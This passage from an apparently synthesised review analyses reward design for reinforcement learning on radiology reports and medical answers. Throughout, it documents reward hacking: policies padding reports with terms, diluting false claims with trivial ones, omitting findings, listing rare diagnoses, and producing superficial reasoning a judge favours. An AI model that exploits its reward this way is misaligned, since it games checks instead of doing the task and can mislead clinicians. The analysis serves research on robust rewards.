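The reward included BERTScore to keep the text close to the radiologist's, but it had little influence. Under the team's formula, getting one positive label right instead of wrong in the findings adds about 0.08 to the total reward. BERTScore would have to rise by 0.27 to add as much, but it rose only from 0.627 to 0.631 over the whole of reinforcement learning. Zhao and colleagues argue that the shorter text preserves clinical accuracy. The CheXbert scores support this for the 14 headings they cover, but no radiologist checked what the shorter text left out.

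### X-rays from other hospitals

Zhang and colleagues tested their models trained on the Boston data on IU X-Ray. The average of seven metrics rose from 0.403 with fine-tuning alone to 0.435 with EditGRPO, which they present as evidence that reinforcement learning generalises better. However, four of the seven metrics are versions of CheXbert F1, and those four account for about 99% of the gain. GREEN, the held-out metric, barely changed, from 0.642 to 0.645. The improvement in detecting common diseases therefore carried over to IU X-Ray, but the improvement on GREEN did not.

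The reported gains are much larger on PadChest-GR, a Spanish collection, where the average rose from 0.174 to 0.260, but these figures are hard to trust. Most of the scores listed for the fine-tuned Boston model match, to four decimal places, those listed elsewhere in the paper for a different model trained on PadChest-GR itself. The row for GRPO without the two divisions has the same problem, so at least one of the tables probably contains a copying error.

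UniRG has the broadest test of this kind. Liu and colleagues trained a version without any Indiana data and tested it on IU X-Ray and on 11,815 private studies from other American facilities. It beat earlier models on both, but those models had different architectures and training data, so their scores are a poor baseline for judging the reward. UniRG's own fine-tuned version, tested on the same X-rays, would be a better baseline.

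ARIVE has no results from another hospital, since both of its test sets come from MIMIC-CXR.

### Blinded readings by radiologists

ARIVE is the only one of the three systems whose reports a radiologist graded. An experienced radiologist graded reports on 100 cases from MIMIC-CXR from 1 (unusable) to 5 (usable without changes), with the X-ray, the reason for the examination and any earlier scan available. The reports came from ARIVE, the radiologists who had originally read the scans, and two other models, PriorRG (a small model built for radiology reports) and Qwen3.5 (a general-purpose model with 397 billion parameters).

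| Source of report | Mean grade | Needed minor edits at most | RadGraph F1 | CheXbert micro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original radiologist | 3.88 | 81% | – | – |
| Qwen3.5 | 3.51 | 56% | 0.200 | 0.535 |
| ARIVE | 3.47 | 50% | 0.271 | 0.603 |
| PriorRG | 3.31 | 40% | 0.270 | 0.537 |

ARIVE scored higher than Qwen3.5 on every automatic clinical metric, some by a wide margin, but the radiologist rated the two about equally. ARIVE got a higher grade than Qwen3.5 in 31 cases and a lower one in 34. It did somewhat better against PriorRG, with 30 higher grades and 19 lower, but a split at least that uneven would happen by chance about 15% of the time if the two were equally good.

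The developers have a plausible explanation for the tie with Qwen3.5. They used another language model to list the observations in each report and found 216 in Qwen3.5's reports that were missing from the references, compared with 66 in ARIVE's. The automatic metrics count these as errors, but a radiologist looking at the X-ray may agree with some of them, especially since the original reports scored only 3.88. If so, ARIVE leads on the metrics partly because it tends to omit observations that the original radiologist might have left out.

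One reader graded the reports, and the grading did not include ARIVE's own fine-tuned version. It therefore can't show whether the mixed reward made the reports better, worse or no different in a radiologist's judgment.

There is little other human evidence. In *Multi-Modal Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Radiology Report Generation* (2026), six physicians compared the trained system's reports with the originals and were almost evenly divided, slightly favouring the system's. They saw only ten X-rays, and again none of the reports came from the model before reinforcement learning. The two radiologists in the 2022 study by Delbrouck and colleagues compared one mixed reward with another. Human evaluation is uncommon in the field. *Recent advances in artificial intelligence for radiology report generation* found it for only 4 of the 14 models it surveyed.

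### How closely metrics follow radiologists' error counts

With so few readings, most claims about quality depend on how closely the metrics match a radiologist's judgement. Researchers usually test this on ReXVal, for which radiologists counted the errors in 200 generated reports on 50 studies. They measure agreement with Kendall's τ, which is the share of report pairs that the metric ranks in the same order as the radiologists, minus the share it ranks in the opposite order. A τ of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means none. Leaving ties aside, a τ of 0.6 means that 80% of the pairs are in the right order.

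According to *Faithful AI in Medicine*, the team that developed RadCliQ in 2023 found that BLEU and CheXpert F1 agreed poorly with radiologists and that BERTScore and RadGraph F1 were more reliable. *FineRadScore* (2024) reports a τ of 0.615 (95% confidence interval 0.450 to 0.749) for RadCliQ on the 40 reports not used to fit its weights.

That figure is less impressive than it looks, because *RadRef* (2026) reports that the length of a report alone has a τ of 0.546 with the number of errors in it. Complicated cases produce longer reports, which have more chances for error, so much of the apparent agreement may come from telling hard cases from easy ones. In *Image-aware Evaluation of Generated Medical Reports* (2024), the existing metrics had τ values between 0.345 and 0.515 on ReXVal, so a word count would have matched or beaten all of them. GRPO always compares reports on the same X-ray,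 so it needs a metric that can tell better reports from worse ones within a single case. *RadRef* recommends also testing metrics on reports of the same X-ray.

*RadEval* includes such a test, in which radiologists marked the errors in three generated reports for each of 208 studies and separated clinically significant errors from minor ones. Within each study, higher GREEN scores were only weakly associated with fewer clinically significant errors (|τ| = 0.195). The associations were weaker still for BERTScore (0.160) and BLEU (0.153). When the researchers pooled all 624 reports, RadGraph F1 had no statistically significant relationship with errors, and reports with higher CheXbert scores had slightly more errors. Differences in difficulty between cases may explain the CheXbert result.

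The breakdown by type of error is more useful for judging a mixture:

| Type of significant error | Best metric | Strength of τ | Significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed finding | SRR-BERT | 0.512 | Yes |
| Poor grammar or readability | RadCliQ | 0.350 | Yes |
| False finding | GREEN | 0.082 | No |
| Wrong location | BERTScore | 0.068 | No |
| Wrong severity | RadEvalBERTScore, a BERTScore trained on radiology text | 0.033 | No |

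CheXbert scored 0.503 on detecting missed findings, almost as good as SRR-BERT. This supports using a label score to discourage a policy from leaving out diseases. But even the best metric did not reliably detect an invented finding, an effusion on the wrong side or a "small" that should have been "large". A sum of these metrics would presumably have trouble with the same errors. Some categories had few examples, so *RadEval* may have missed a weak relationship, but a strong one would probably have shown up.

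Results on harder cases are similar. For *CRIMSON* (2026), which introduces a new judge-based metric, three chest radiologists reviewed 30 sets of reports that differed in clinically subtle ways. Earlier metrics agreed with them on fewer than 35% of the sets. The developers of a rival metric chose the cases, so this is more a stress test than an estimate of everyday performance. On a separate set of 50 reports, the τ between RadCliQ and the number of significant errors was 0.34.

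### Errors that all the terms share

Research on reward models had already found that several scorers can make the same errors. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023) trained general-purpose language models against ensembles, which combine the scores that several reward models give each response. An ensemble reduced over-optimisation compared with a single reward model. It worked better when its members were pretrained separately than when they differed only in fine-tuning, presumably because their errors were less alike. But some forms of hacking persisted in every ensemble because all the members made similar errors.

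A simple model shows why. Suppose each of n scorers gives a report its true quality q, plus an error b that they all share, plus an independent error eᵢ with variance σ². Their average is

R = q + b + (1/n) Σ eᵢ

The variance of the last term is σ²/n, so going from one scorer to four halves the typical size of the independent error. Adding scorers does not change the shared error b. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves a version of this for trained policies. As an ensemble grows, the policy approaches the best one for the average reward, even if that average is biased.

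Clinical metrics are more varied than retrained copies of one reward model, which should help. But the text metrics in these rewards all rely on the same reference report rather than the X-ray, so they share any errors caused by what the radiologist overlooked or chose not to mention.

Suppose a model is certain that an image shows a small nodule, but radiologists mention such nodules only a quarter of the time. In a report with a RadGraph F1 of 0.6, adding an entity raises the score on average only if it has more than a 30% chance of matching the reference, so the policy scores higher by leaving the nodule out. CheXbert F1 and GREEN use the same reference and would usually favour leaving it out too. Adding them to the reward makes the policy better at predicting what a radiologist would write, including what the radiologist would omit.

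ARIVE's location term rewards the model for drawing a box in the right place on the image, but it does not check whether anything abnormal is there. The developers also kept only regions that the original report mentioned. The reward subtracts 0.05 for each box beyond the expected number, so a model can lose reward for examining an extra part of the lung.

Radiologists' error counts can have the same weakness if the radiologists work from the reference report. *RadEval* has a category for comparisons with earlier scans that are "not in reference", which suggests that its radiologists relied at least partly on the reference report. *A Clinical Evaluation of Conformal Prediction for Chest Radiograph Report Generation* (2026) avoids this weakness. Its two radiologists checked the generated reports for 97 studies against the images, and graded the original reports by the same rules instead of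 assuming they were correct.

Automatic scores can also use the image. The metric proposed in *Image-aware Evaluation of Generated Medical Reports* had a τ of 0.718 on ReXVal, well above the older metrics and above report length. A policy might learn to exploit such a score too, but the score's errors would at least differ from those of the reference report, as the errors of an additional term in a mixed reward should.

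## Does introducing the terms in stages help?

Most of the mixed rewards described so far keep the same weights throughout training. A staged reward changes them partway through, as UniRG did when it added a judge in its second epoch. The aim is for the policy to learn each skill more easily after learning the previous one, and to find fewer exploits during training.

In theory the order need not matter. If training maximises a reward R minus a KL penalty of strength β, and continues until nothing more can improve, it arrives at the policy

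π*(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) · exp(R(x, y) / β)

where y is a report on the X-ray x. Only the final reward appears in this formula. An exploit that pays under the final weights still pays, whatever the policy learned first. Real runs stop well short of this point, however, and a policy can reinforce only the reports that it samples. An early stage can therefore make a difference by changing which reports the policy is writing when the later terms arrive.

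### From wording to diagnosis

Wang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond N-grams*, built the most explicit curriculum of this kind for medical reports, called HiMed-RL. They fine-tuned a general-purpose model with 3 billion parameters on medical reports, then applied GRPO with 16 sampled reports per case. The low-level part of their reward is

R_low = w_t R_token + w_c R_concept + w_f R_format

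R_token is a BLEU-style count of word sequences shared with the reference. R_concept combines ROUGE-L, METEOR and a bonus for medical keywords. R_format is 1 if the output has the required structure and −1 if it doesn't.

The other part, R_semantic, comes from a 30-billion-parameter judge model. It compares the generated report with the reference and gives up to one point each for accuracy, relevance and completeness. The team based these criteria on STARD 2015, which are guidelines for writing up studies of diagnostic tests. They are a slightly odd basis for grading a report on one patient.

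A schedule moves weight from the low-level part to the judge. At training step t,

R(t) = α₁(t) R_low + α₂(t) R_semantic

α₁(t) = max(1 − t/T, α_min), α₂(t) = 1 − α₁(t)

In the version the team chose, T is 10,000 and α_min is 0.1. The judge's weight is 0% at the start, 50% at step 5,000, and 90% from step 9,000 onwards.

The judge's score probably becomes the larger influence sooner than these weights suggest, because a term's influence in GRPO depends on its weight multiplied by its spread. The judge's total can range from 0 to 3, while overlap scores for reports on the same X-ray tend to be close together. If the standard deviations within a group were 0.3 for the judge and 0.05 for the low-level part, the two would have equal influence when the judge's weight reached one-seventh, at about step 1,430.

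A more basic problem is that the keyword bonus doesn't use the reference. It adds a fixed amount for each listed keyword in the generated report, up to a cap. Below the cap, "pneumonia" adds the same amount whether or not the patient has pneumonia. The cap only limits how much a policy can gain by piling up terms.

*DobicVLM* (2026) describes a similar reward for chest X-ray reports, which gives credit for mentioning phrases from an anatomical list, such as "costophrenic angles". Naming a body part is less dangerous than naming a disease, but the anatomy component, the required headings and an acceptable length together make up 65% of the total weight. A report could therefore get almost two-thirds of the maximum reward without one correct finding.

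### A contradictory report early in training

Wang, Gao and their co-workers describe what they call reward hacking of their low-level reward, the token term. Early in training, the model wrote a report that described "diffuse interstitial opacities" but also stated that the lungs were clear. Its conclusion, pneumonia and congestive heart failure, did not match the reference at all, yet the report scored well on the token term. The team thinks the model was adding professional terms to raise its score. Later, when the judge had more weight, the model's report on the case was coherent, agreed with the reference and scored well on all three levels.

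This example supports using a judge more than it supports introducing the terms in stages. The contradiction appeared while the schedule gave little weight to the judge, the only term that assesses the report as a whole. A reward with fixed weights would have penalised it from the first step. This is also only one example, and without the fine-tuned model's report on the same X-ray, it is hard to tell whether reinforcement learning introduced the contradiction or failed to remove it.

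The training curve is similarly ambiguous. The accuracy reward rose slowly and unsteadily at first, then faster as weight moved to the judge. One would expect this faster rise whether or not the early phase had prepared the model for it.

### Was it the schedule or the final weights?

The team compared five schedules against one fixed reward on MIMIC-CXR. RaTEScore is the most useful metric for this comparison because it was not part of the reward.

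| Weights | Judge's weight at the end of the schedule | ROUGE-L | METEOR | RaTEScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 0.5 | 0.264 | 0.211 | 0.525 |
| T = 10,000, α_min = 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.272 | 0.219 | 0.535 |
| T = 5,000, α_min = 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.266 | 0.214 | 0.536 |
| T = 20,000, α_min = 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.269 | 0.218 | 0.539 |
| T = 10,000, α_min = 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.271 | 0.220 | 0.544 |
| T = 10,000, α_min = 0 | 1.0 | 0.268 | 0.216 | 0.541 |

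Every schedule beat the fixed weights on all three scores, which is the best evidence for staging in this study. But every schedule also ended with more weight on the judge than the 50% it had in the fixed reward. With T at 10,000, RaTEScore was 0.535 when the judge's final weight was 70%, 0.544 at 90% and 0.541 at 100%, compared with 0.525 for the fixed reward. The same pattern would be expected if the early phase contributed nothing and the judge simply worked better with more than half the weight. A fixed reward with 90% on the judge would separate the two explanations, but the comparison does not include one.

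The paper gives one figure for each setting, with no repeated runs. *SDR* (2026) gives a rough idea of how much scores might vary by chance. For a 2-billion-parameter model trained with GRPO on the concluding sections of chest X-ray reports, it reports standard deviations over five random seeds of between 0.002 and 0.006 for BERTScore and RadGraph F1, and up to 0.010 for CheXbert F1. If RaTEScore varies about as much, the gap of 0.019 between the chosen schedule and the fixed weights is probably real, but the gap of 0.003 between the two best schedules is too small to be meaningful. The chosen schedule's scores also exactly match those in the paper's main results, so the team seems to have picked the schedule on its final test data.

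A separate experiment removed parts of the reward and measured the effect by ROUGE-L, which is also part of the concept term. On MIMIC-CXR, the token and concept terms together reached 0.258, and adding the judge raised this to 0.271. Adding the judge also reduced the weight on ROUGE-L in the reward, so the gain didn't come simply from rewarding ROUGE-L more. Still, a report that denies the only finding can have a very high ROUGE-L, so the gain is weak evidence that the judge made the diagnoses more accurate, which was its purpose. On the CheXpert collection, three smaller judges slightly lowered ROUGE-L, from 0.138 to between 0.133 and 0.135. Only the 30-billion-parameter judge raised it, to 0.157.

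The headline result comes from PadChest-GR, the Spanish collection, which the team did not use for training. HiMed-RL's RaTEScore was 0.371. The results table lists this as a gain of 12.1%, which is relative to Lingshu, a medical model that scored 0.331. The gain is 6.6% over the general-purpose Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which scored 0.348. The abstract in the conference proceedings lists a gain of 10.8%, which matches neither comparison. On the three collections used for in-domain tests, HiMed-RL's RaTEScore was 0.002 to 0.016 higher than the best competitor's.

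These comparisons are between whole systems with different training data, so they don't isolate the effect of the schedule. The published results are also based on automatic scores, with no ratings by radiologists.

### Diagnosis first, wording later

There is a good argument for rewarding accuracy before wording. After supervised fine-tuning, a model already writes much like a radiologist but lacks accuracy, so starting with wording devotes the first part of training to the skill that needs the least improvement.

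Lu and colleagues, who rewarded only CheXbert F1 before adding a BLEU term, trained in this order. The added term was BLEU-2, which counts shared single words and pairs, at a weight of 0.25. On MIMIC-CXR, they compared this staged reward with F1 alone and with both terms from the start:

| Training | CheXbert F1 | BLEU-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 0.385 | 0.094 |
| F1 throughout | 0.514 | 0.046 |
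| F1 and BLEU-2 throughout | 0.510 | 0.081 |
| F1 first, then F1 and BLEU-2 | 0.516 | 0.097 |

Training on F1 alone greatly improved the labels but halved BLEU-4. Adding the language term in the second phase returned BLEU-4 to about its starting level without lowering F1.

Lu and colleagues conclude that mixing the terms from the start forces the model to sacrifice accuracy for style, but the evidence for this is weak. The mixed reward's F1 was only 0.004 below that of F1 alone and 0.006 below that of the staged reward, and differences this small could easily come from the random seed. The effect on BLEU-4 is larger and more surprising, since the staged run trained on BLEU-2 for only part of the time and still scored higher than the run that used it throughout.

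Tied groups might explain this. In 16.9% of groups in the data that Lu and colleagues selected for training, all the sampled reports earned the same reward. Such a group has no effect under F1 alone, but once BLEU-2 is added to the reward, small differences in BLEU-2 determine the group's entire update. If the first phase makes the model's diagnoses more consistent, more groups will be tied on F1 by the second phase, and BLEU-2 will have more influence at the same weight. If this conjecture is right, the benefit came from the way GRPO scales rewards and not from any natural order of learning.

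Reports can also differ greatly and still get the same CheXbert F1. Lu and colleagues ran their staged method on all the training data and on a selected 20%, and both versions reached an F1 of 0.516. But the version with all the data scored 0.311 on GREEN and 0.289 on RadGraph F1, while the other scored 0.258 and 0.231. Their comparison of staged and unstaged rewards includes only CheXbert scores and BLEU-4, so it has no independent measure of whether staging improved the reports.

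### Bringing in a judge late

A third schedule adds a judge, GREEN, and later removes it. In *CARE-X*, Ranjit, Porya and colleagues (2026) trained a chest X-ray model in three stages using DAPO, a variant of GRPO. For the first 5,000 steps, BERTScore and RadGraph F1 each had half the weight. For the next 6,000, GREEN had half and the other two had a quarter each. For the last 7,500, they dropped GREEN and restored the original weights.

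They say they introduced the scores in stages to avoid reward hacking, because a policy trained on all three from the start might exploit correlations between them instead of writing better reports. This explanation is plausible but vague, and they do not report a run with all three from the start to test it.

A clearer reason for care is that GREEN can reward padding, as Hein and colleagues found when they trained on it. *RadAgent* (2026), a paper on chest CT reports, gives an example in which the reference report lists many normal structures, a significant effusion around both lungs and small kidney stones. A report that copied the normal statements but denied the effusion scored 0.88 on GREEN, while a short report that correctly mentioned the effusion scored 0.22. CARE-X's last stage might trim any padding that the model learned in the second stage, because RadGraph F1 falls when a report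 contains entities that the reference lacks. Comparing report lengths after each stage would be a simple test of this.

On MIMIC-CXR, the finished model improved on scores outside its reward. RaTEScore rose from 0.584 after fine-tuning to 0.607 after reinforcement learning, and BLEU rose from 0.234 to 0.262. On another collection, CheXpert Plus, however, the similarity of CheXbert vectors fell from 0.448 to 0.418.

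Ranjit and colleagues rely most on CRIMSON, a judge-based metric that penalises errors according to their clinical urgency. Their model scored 0.236 on MIMIC-CXR, compared with 0.170 for MedVersa, and also led on the other three collections. They present this as independent confirmation that the gains from reinforcement learning are real. However, they have no CRIMSON score for their own model before reinforcement learning, so they cannot tell how much of the lead it already had. None of these figures can isolate the effect of the three stages either.

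*RadAgent* uses staging more as a correction for a fault that its developers expected the earlier reward to cause. Its policy is a language model that calls other programs to examine a CT scan, and the reward covers both the report and the model's use of these tools. For the first 90 of 150 training steps, the reward encourages the model to try a variety of tools. After that, the weight on variety falls from 0.5 to 0.2 and a judge begins to score how well the model follows a diagnostic checklist. The developers added the judge because a model may begin to ignore the checklist after enough training.

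*CLARity* (2025), a method for teaching models to reason consistently, provides the most direct evidence that a judge can be introduced too early. When its developers removed the first stage and used the judge throughout, the answers became much shorter and worse. The model had quickly learned to produce the simple, superficial reasoning that the judge scored highly, which the developers call reward hacking. The evidence is limited because another language model assessed the quality of the answers and the setting is far from radiology, but the experiment did test the first stage directly by removing it.

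### A hierarchy of sections

Some designs sound staged without being so. Du, Yang and Li (2025), in *RadHiera*, describe a reward that first optimises the whole report, then improves its diagnostic conclusion, and finally makes the conclusion consistent with the findings. Radiologists usually write these as separate sections, called the findings and the impression. But the reward simply adds the three terms at every step:

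r = r_base + r_imp + r_consist

The base term combines a language score with a score for matching medical entities. For each condition, the impression term adds points for a correct diagnosis and subtracts them for a missed or invented one, with larger weights for dangerous conditions such as pneumothorax. The consistency term is 1 if every disease label in the impression also occurs in the findings, and 0 otherwise.

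The consistency term alone would be easy to satisfy, because an impression that mentions no disease always passes, and so does one that repeats a false finding. The impression term counters both loopholes by comparing the diagnosis with the reference. This is a reason to use the two terms together, since introducing consistency first would leave both loopholes open until the impression term was added.

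Du and colleagues tested the combinations on MIMIC-CXR, with F1 measured on the impression:

| Reward | CheXbert F1 | Consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Base only | 0.368 | 0.772 |
| Base and consistency | 0.368 | 0.789 |
| Base and impression | 0.359 | 0.821 |
| All three | 0.394 | 0.851 |

The impression term raised the consistency score by 0.049, while the consistency term, which directly rewards that score, raised it by only 0.017. Adding the impression term without the consistency term slightly lowered the accuracy of the diagnoses, and F1 improved only when both terms were present. The two terms may depend on each other, but each combination was run only once, so the pattern could also be due to chance.

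Some of the paper's other figures are hard to accept. An earlier version, RadFlow, also gave extra training on the lowest-scoring 10% of reports and restricted updates on clinically critical cases. RadHiera does neither, yet its results on IU X-Ray and ReXGradient are identical to RadFlow's on all five metrics that the two versions share. On MIMIC-CXR, BERTScore rose from 0.401 to 0.421 between versions and RadGraph F1 rose from 0.252 to 0.282, but the score based on RadCliQ stayed at 0.939. That score should have improved too, because RadCliQ is calculated partly from those two metrics. Some figures may be left over from the earlier version.

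### Has anyone compared the orders?

None of these studies trained a report generator on the same terms in both orders. The HiMed-RL team did not try moving from the judge towards wording, and Lu and colleagues did not try starting with BLEU. Each team's order beat a fixed mixture. Since the two orders are roughly opposite, the benefit may have little to do with which skill comes first.

Their published scores can't answer the question either. The HiMed-RL paper reports RaTEScore but not CheXbert F1, and Lu and colleagues report the reverse. On the wording scores both papers report, HiMed-RL has the higher METEOR (0.220 against 0.141) and ROUGE-L (0.271 against 0.253), and Lu and colleagues' method has the higher BLEU-4 (0.097 against 0.052). Even these scores may not be comparable, because the teams prepared their data separately.

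Research on other tasks comes closer to a direct test. *Compositional Reward Models for Conditional Medical Image Generation* (2026) uses gates to make later reward terms depend on success with earlier ones. It compares different orders of three groups of terms, keeping the terms and training budget fixed. The intended order earned the highest reward. Putting the last group first earned less, because the model then got little benefit from the other two. But the comparison uses the training reward, which a model could also raise by learning to exploit it. The gates also apply to each output separately, so early and late terms can both be active in the same training step.

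*Med-R³* (2025) concerns medical question answering with retrieved documents. Applying the rewards from all three training stages at once gave an average score 4.82% lower than introducing them in sequence. The paper attributes part of this drop to conflicts between the rewards. It also examines the order of the stages, but those stages teach retrieval and reasoning, so the results cannot show whether a report generator should learn wording or diagnosis first.

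The timing of each change may matter as much as the order. In *DHRCL* (2026), which trains models to write code, moving to the next stage according to trends in training scored higher than either switching at preset points or using a fixed mixture. HiMed-RL, CARE-X and RadAgent change their weights at step numbers chosen in advance, regardless of what the policy has learned by then.

A fair comparison of the two orders in radiology would be relatively easy to run, because HiMed-RL and Lu and colleagues' method both start from 3-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5-VL and use MIMIC-CXR. Two runs could start from the same fine-tuned model, one rewarding wording first and the other diagnosis first. Both would finish with the same mixture of rewards, so that the final reward weights could not explain the result. A third run would use that mixture from the start. With several seeds for each run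 and a held-out measure that radiologists trust, any remaining difference would be due to the order.

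## How can a factual-accuracy term itself be gamed?

A mixed reward relies on its factual term to measure medical quality. Developers usually build that term from precision, the share of stated claims that are right, and recall, the share of needed claims that the text states. A model can raise precision by dropping doubtful claims, or recall by adding guesses, without getting better at medicine.

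### One sure finding or a list of 25

Suppose an X-ray shows five things the report should mention: a pleural effusion, an enlarged heart, a broken rib, a lung nodule and a misplaced feeding tube. A terse report mentions only the effusion. An ordinary report mentions the effusion, the heart and the tube, but also a pneumonia and a pneumothorax that are not there. A third report lists 25 conditions, including all five real ones.

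| Report | Claims | Right | Precision | Recall | Simple average | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terse | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.33 |
| Ordinary | 5 | 3 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Everything | 25 | 5 | 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.33 |

The terse report scores highest under a precision-only reward, and the list under a recall-only reward. The simple average of precision and recall does not distinguish between the three reports. F1 scores the ordinary report highest because F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which stays close to the lower of the two.

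The same preferences appear when a model decides whether to add one more claim. Let p be the probability that the claim is both right and needed. Adding it raises expected precision only if p is higher than the precision of the text so far, so a report with one certain finding can only lose by continuing. Expected recall rises whenever p is above zero. Many developers use a weighted version of F1, in which β above 1 favours recall:

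F_β = (1 + β²) × precision × recall / (β² × precision + recall)

Here the claim is worth adding if p > F_β / (1 + β²). With β = 1, the threshold is half the F1 score, which may explain the very short reports Gundersen and colleagues got from RadGraph F1. With β = 2, it is a fifth of the F2 score. For any β, the threshold does not depend on how much harm a wrong claim would do.

*Clinically Accurate Chest X-Ray Report Generation* (2019) describes an early radiology model rewarded for accurate disease labels. Its precision was strong but its recall was much worse, which the paper attributes to the reward. Most labels are negative for most patients, and plain accuracy is highest when the model reports a disease only if it is more likely present than absent. The paper adds that the right balance depends on the setting, because screening needs high recall, while a doctor in intensive care who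 already suspects a disease needs precision to confirm it.

Precision can also reward true statements that do not answer the question. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, trained general-purpose models at Meta against a program that checks each claim by web search. In an early experiment they asked who Leon Wildes was. The model replied that he was an immigration attorney, then gave a long series of correct facts about immigration law. They settled on a reward with three parts:

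R = S / (T + 1) + λ log(1 + S) + μB

T is the number of claims and S is the number that the search supports. B is 1 if a judge prefers the answer to one from the original model, and 0 otherwise. Adding 1 to T already discourages very short answers, since one correct claim scores 0.50 and fifty correct claims score 0.98. The logarithm rewards detail, though each further claim adds less, and B discourages irrelevance. On six test sets, precision rose by an average of 23.1 percentage points and the number of supported claims by 23%. The questions were not specifically medical, and the search could not identify facts that the model had left out.

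### Diluting errors instead of correcting them

The Baichuan-M3 Team (2026), in *Baichuan-M3*, met both problems in medical question answering. Its model's predecessor had trained mainly on rubrics. As scores levelled off, that model chased the remaining points by adding rarer clinical details, which made false statements more likely. The obvious remedy is to split each answer into claims, check them against medical sources, and subtract a penalty:

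R = R_task − α × (failed claims / all claims)

The team describes two ways to game a penalty based on an answer's error rate. A model can dilute its errors by adding trivial claims. If two of an answer's ten claims are false, adding ten true ones halves the error rate but leaves both false claims in place. A model can also become too conservative and shorten its answers, because an answer with fewer claims has fewer that can fail the check.

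To prevent dilution, the team groups claims with similar meanings and counts each group once. It then weights each group:

R_fact = −Σ wₖfₖ / Σ wₖ

Here fₖ is 1 if the search results refute the claim or are inconclusive, and 0 if they support it. The weight wₖ is the claim's highest similarity to any sentence in the answer, which the team intends as a measure of how central the claim is.

Grouping equivalent claims should stop a model from padding its answer with paraphrases, but it does less to stop padding with ten different trivial facts. Weighting each claim by its similarity to the sentence it comes from may not help much either. A trivial claim that takes up a whole sentence will closely resemble that sentence and get a high weight, while a wrong dose inside a long sentence may get a lower one.

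Against conservatism, the team applies the penalty only to answers that already do well on the rubric:

R = R_task + λ(R_task) × R_fact

The gate λ is a smooth S-shaped curve. It applies 0.7% of the penalty at a task reward of 0.75, half at 0.85 and 99.3% at 0.95. The model can therefore learn to give full answers before errors are heavily penalised.

The gate has a drawback that the paper does not discuss. An answer with a task reward of 0.70 loses almost no reward for its false claims, so training discourages false claims least on the questions the model handles worst. In the steep middle of the curve, a higher task reward can also lower the total reward. If a fifth of an answer's weighted claims fail, its total reward is 0.785 at a task reward of 0.80 but 0.715 at 0.90. The formula implies that this can happen only when more than 8% of the weighted claims fail.

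The team compared the finished model with a version trained without the factual term:

| Model | HealthBench score | Claims refuted | Claims uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the factual term | 66.2 | 4.68% | 3.64% |
| With the factual term | 65.1 | 2.45% | 2.07% |

The factual term roughly halved the failures but lowered the HealthBench score by 1.1 points. In a separate experiment from an earlier checkpoint, training on the task reward alone raised the HealthBench score to about 0.68, but the hallucination rate also rose, to 0.08. A constant penalty lowered the hallucination rate but severely reduced the HealthBench score, which is consistent with the model becoming too conservative. The full method ended with a HealthBench score of about 0.665 and a hallucination rate of about 0.035. These results support the full method as a whole, but the team did not test the grouping, the weights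 and the gate separately, so the gate's own contribution is unknown.

The checks used in training also have gaps. The system uses a small model to extract claims quickly, but in a comparison that model missed 27.2% of the claims GPT-5 found. Any false claims it misses are not penalised. The system also reuses old verdicts for claims with similar meanings, and the team acknowledges that it may treat claims with slightly different dosages as equivalent. The evaluation avoided both shortcuts by using GPT-5 to extract claims and running a fresh search for each one, so the halved error rate is fairly good evidence of real improvement.

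Rewarding recall caused a different problem when the team trained the model to interview simulated patients. Rewarding the whole conversation for the information it gathered raised the rubric score, but the model also asked more redundant questions. A repetition penalty on the whole conversation reduced the redundancy but made the questioning much less logical. Cutting the reward only for the exchange that contained the repetition worked better.

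### Rare diseases and vague diagnoses

A model that names possible diagnoses can game recall more directly, because one match may be enough. *Reinforcement Learning for Evidence-Seeking Diagnostic Reasoning with Large Language Models*, by Hua, Hu and colleagues, describes a 7-billion-parameter model that works on pathology cases. The model reads the patient's history and a description of the tissue, lists possible diagnoses, requests tests, and gives a final diagnosis once it has the results. Models learned the two tricks described earlier, adding rare diseases to every list and giving vague diagnoses.

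The team uses two checks against this. The judge looks for diagnoses that contradict the known answer or basic medical knowledge. It also tests for vagueness by comparing each diagnosis with the near misses that the original pathologists rejected. If the answer is one type of lymphoma and the pathologists had ruled out two others, "lymphoid tumour" would match all three and fail. A response that fails either check gets no credit for a match and loses a further 0.3.

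Only 384 of the 959 training cases list the rejected alternatives, so the vagueness check cannot work on the other 60%. It could also penalise a model for being vague when the evidence does not justify a more specific answer. The paper's ablation study has no run without the penalty, so it does not measure the effect of the two checks.

The study does measure a related change to the reward. If the correct diagnosis is in position i on a list of n, the model earns

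R = e^(−i/τ) / Σⱼ e^(−j/τ), with j running from 1 to n

A correct diagnosis gets a higher reward when it is nearer the top of the list and when the list is shorter. The setting τ controls how much the list's length affects the reward. In the table, the first value applies to cases with only the initial information and the second to cases with test results.

| Reward | Correct diagnosis on initial list | Final diagnosis correct | Mean length of initial list |
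|---|---|---|---|
| 1 for any match | 62.4% | 31.4% | 9.56 |
| τ = 0.8 for both | 65.2% | 32.5% | 8.66 |
| τ = 1.5 for both | 57.2% | 31.6% | 7.25 |
| τ = 0.8, then 1.5 | 64.8% | 38.2% | 7.39 |

Rewarding any match equally produced the longest lists of diagnoses. Using τ = 1.5 throughout shortened the lists by more than two diagnoses, but they omitted the correct one more often. The mixed setting avoided this loss of recall and gave the best final diagnoses.

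The formula may explain why τ = 0.8 shortened the lists so little. If the correct diagnosis comes first, going from one entry to two lowers the reward by 0.22, but going from five to ten lowers it by only 0.001. A correct guess in sixth place receives a reward of about 0.001. The reward therefore removes most of the benefit of adding rare diseases at the end of the list, but gives the model hardly any reason to delete them.

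### Checking notes against the conversation

*Optimizing Long-Form Clinical Text Generation with Claim-Based Rewards* (Jhaveri, Kim and colleagues, 2025) combines precision and recall in the reward for a model that writes notes from doctor-patient conversations. GPT-4o extracts the claims from each conversation once, before training, and from each note the model writes during training. Precision is the share of the note's claims that the conversation supports. Recall is the share of the conversation's claims that the note covers. The reward is their F1 score multiplied by 10, and the method needs no notes written by doctors.

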